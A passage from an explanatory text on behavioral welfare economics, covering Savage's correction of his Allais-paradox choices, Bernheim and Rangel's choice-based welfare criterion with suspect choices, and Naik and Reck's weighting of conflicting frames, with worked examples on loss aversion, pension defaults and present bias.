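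| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage first saw the gambles as plain probabilities, and preferred Gamble 1 in the first pair and Gamble 4 in the second. When he laid the gambles out as tickets, he saw that these preferences conflicted. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble one chooses, so they shouldn't affect the choice. Without them, the two pairs are identical. Savage decided that both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and described this as correcting an error.

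But Savage could also have removed the conflict by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He settled the matter using a third way of presenting the choice, about which he felt more confident. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this line of thought leads to the only right answer.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends this kind of correction without needing an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. A helper could then look for consistent preferences close to the ones a person already has. This answers the objection about psychology, but several consistent sets of preferences may be equally close, as they were for Savage.

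Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that asking someone which of their choices they stand by only produces another choice, which also depends on when and how we ask. If that choice conflicts with the others, we could ask which one they stand by, and so on without end. When a person's earlier and later selves disagree, a question asked in advance, while the temptation is still far away, mostly elicits the earlier self's preference again.

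A person's own correction is therefore more convincing when they can name a fact they missed, such as the price of the other tariff, than when they only report that they now feel differently.

### Relying on choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose to do without hidden preferences. In their approach, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the order of the items on a menu, that may affect the choice but that a policymaker considers irrelevant to the person's good. If a person's choices between two options conflict, neither counts as better.

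To see how this works, imagine one student who values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and at $7.12 when selling. (In the experiment, these were the medians of two separate groups.)

| Money on offer | When choosing | When selling | Which is better for the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | No answer |
| $9 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | Money |

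So there can be clear answers even if the student has no true price for the mug. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the resulting ranking never runs in a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs of options do. Any short list therefore has at least one option that no other option on it beats.

The method gives fewer answers the more a person's choices conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel leave out choices they call suspect. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood the options. For example, suppose someone chooses x when they hear a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by the first choice, because the person probably couldn't read the writing. American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of a car have also made a suspect choice, because they didn't notice the traffic.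 In this approach, a mistake is a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that are not suspect.

This works well for the traveller with the old timetable. We ignore the trips planned with wrong times and look at what the traveller does with the right ones. It doesn't help with the $5 mug, because the student understands the options both times.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, suggests a similar rule for regulators, who should normally respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free of bias. The second condition is harder to apply because a regulator must already have chosen between the two descriptions of loss aversion to decide whether the person who refuses the coin toss is biased. Bernheim and Rangel's test requires knowing only whether the person understood the bet.

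Bernheim and Rangel's approach can still go wrong if nobody notices that a choice is suspect. Naik and Reck discuss the problem of people who don't consider all their options. A shopper who only notices the packet with flashy packaging will buy it every time, so the approach will rank it above a packet they would have preferred. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology or neuroscience to find such cases. But if all of a person's choices about something are suspect, they accept that someone else's judgement must be used instead.

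Bernheim and Rangel doubt that we can tell what a person really wanted from what they choose most often, because there is no obvious way to count. We could describe endless small variations of one situation and so give it as much weight as we liked. People may also think most clearly in an unusual situation.

### Treating one person as several

A policymaker may have to act even where Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives no answer. Naik and Reck point out that economists already face a similar problem when a policy helps some people and hurts others. They often deal with it by giving each person's interests a weight. Naik and Reck do the same with the conflicting choices of one person. They give each frame θ, or way of presenting the choice, a utility function u(x, θ) that fits the choices made in it, and a weight ψ(θ). The weights add up to 1, and the value of an option x is

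w(x) = Σ ψ(θ) · u(x, θ)

A weight can be the probability that a frame reveals what is good for the person, or a moral judgement about how much the frame should count. With the second meaning, the formula is usable even if there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

For the coin toss, let ψ be the weight on the view that losses really are twice as bad. The toss is then worth

ψ · (−2.50) + (1 − ψ) · 2.50 = 2.50 − 5ψ

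and a helper should accept it if ψ is below ½. A helper who can't settle on one weight can consider a range of them and pick the option with the best worst case. If ψ could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the toss is worth at least 50 cents, so the helper accepts. If ψ could be as high as 0.7, the toss might be worth −$1, so the helper refuses.

The same method favours moderate pension defaults. In the example with five workers, a 6% default lost 4 + 6f units and an extreme 20% default lost 15f, where f was the share of the opt-out cost that was real. If the employer's best guess for f is 0.2, the 20% default looks better, with a loss of 3 units instead of 5.2. But if f could be as high as 0.5, the 20% default could lose up to 7.5 units and the 6% default up to 7, so the cautious choice is 6%. Naik and Reck prove a similar result in a simplified model. An extreme default is the cautious choice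 only if the employer is fairly sure that the costs aren't real.

A policy can sometimes make it irrelevant whether loss aversion is a bias. Whether something feels like a loss depends on what a person compares it with. If a policymaker could set that point of comparison at what the person would choose without loss aversion, the person would choose it and feel no loss. Naik and Reck admit that policymakers probably don't have that much influence over how people see their options.

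Naik and Reck's most surprising result concerns present bias. Suppose that on each of three days a person gives that day's pleasure twice the weight of either other day's. If we give all three selves equal weight, each day's pleasure gets a total weight of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The days therefore count equally, and we arrive at the plan the person would have made in advance, without having to call giving in to temptation a mistake. The argument does need each self to care about days that have already passed, which Naik and Reck concede is "philosophically confusing". The argument also fails if the bias changes with age, because some days would then count for more than others.

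Choosing the option with the best worst case has a problem that economists know from comparing different people. Suppose we add 10 units to every outcome under the view that losses are twice as bad, which doesn't change any choice that view predicts. The toss is then worth 7.50 under that view and refusing it is worth 10, while under the other view they are still worth 2.50 and 0. The worst case is now 2.50 for accepting and 0 for refusing, so a helper who allows any weight would accept a toss they would have refused before. To prevent this, someone has to choose a situation to treat as equally good under both views. Refusing the toss is a natural candidate, since nothing is won or lost, but other problems may have no such candidate.

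Researchers also need a way to find the weights. For sugary drinks, they have looked at people who know the health risks and report no trouble with self-control, and assumed that others would drink the same amount if they had the same knowledge and self-control. But others may get a pleasure from drinking on impulse that this group doesn't, and that pleasure may be good for them. Naik and Reck conclude that every method for finding the weights depends on moral judgements that nobody can test.

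Naik and Reck, like Bernheim and Rangel, take their standards from the person's own choices, so neither approach can count a goal as wrong if the person pursues it in every frame. The traveller who collects worthless loyalty points knows the timetable, understands the points and takes the bus however the choice is presented. Bernheim and Rangel would have to say that the bus is better for this traveller, and so would Naik and Reck, whatever weights they used.
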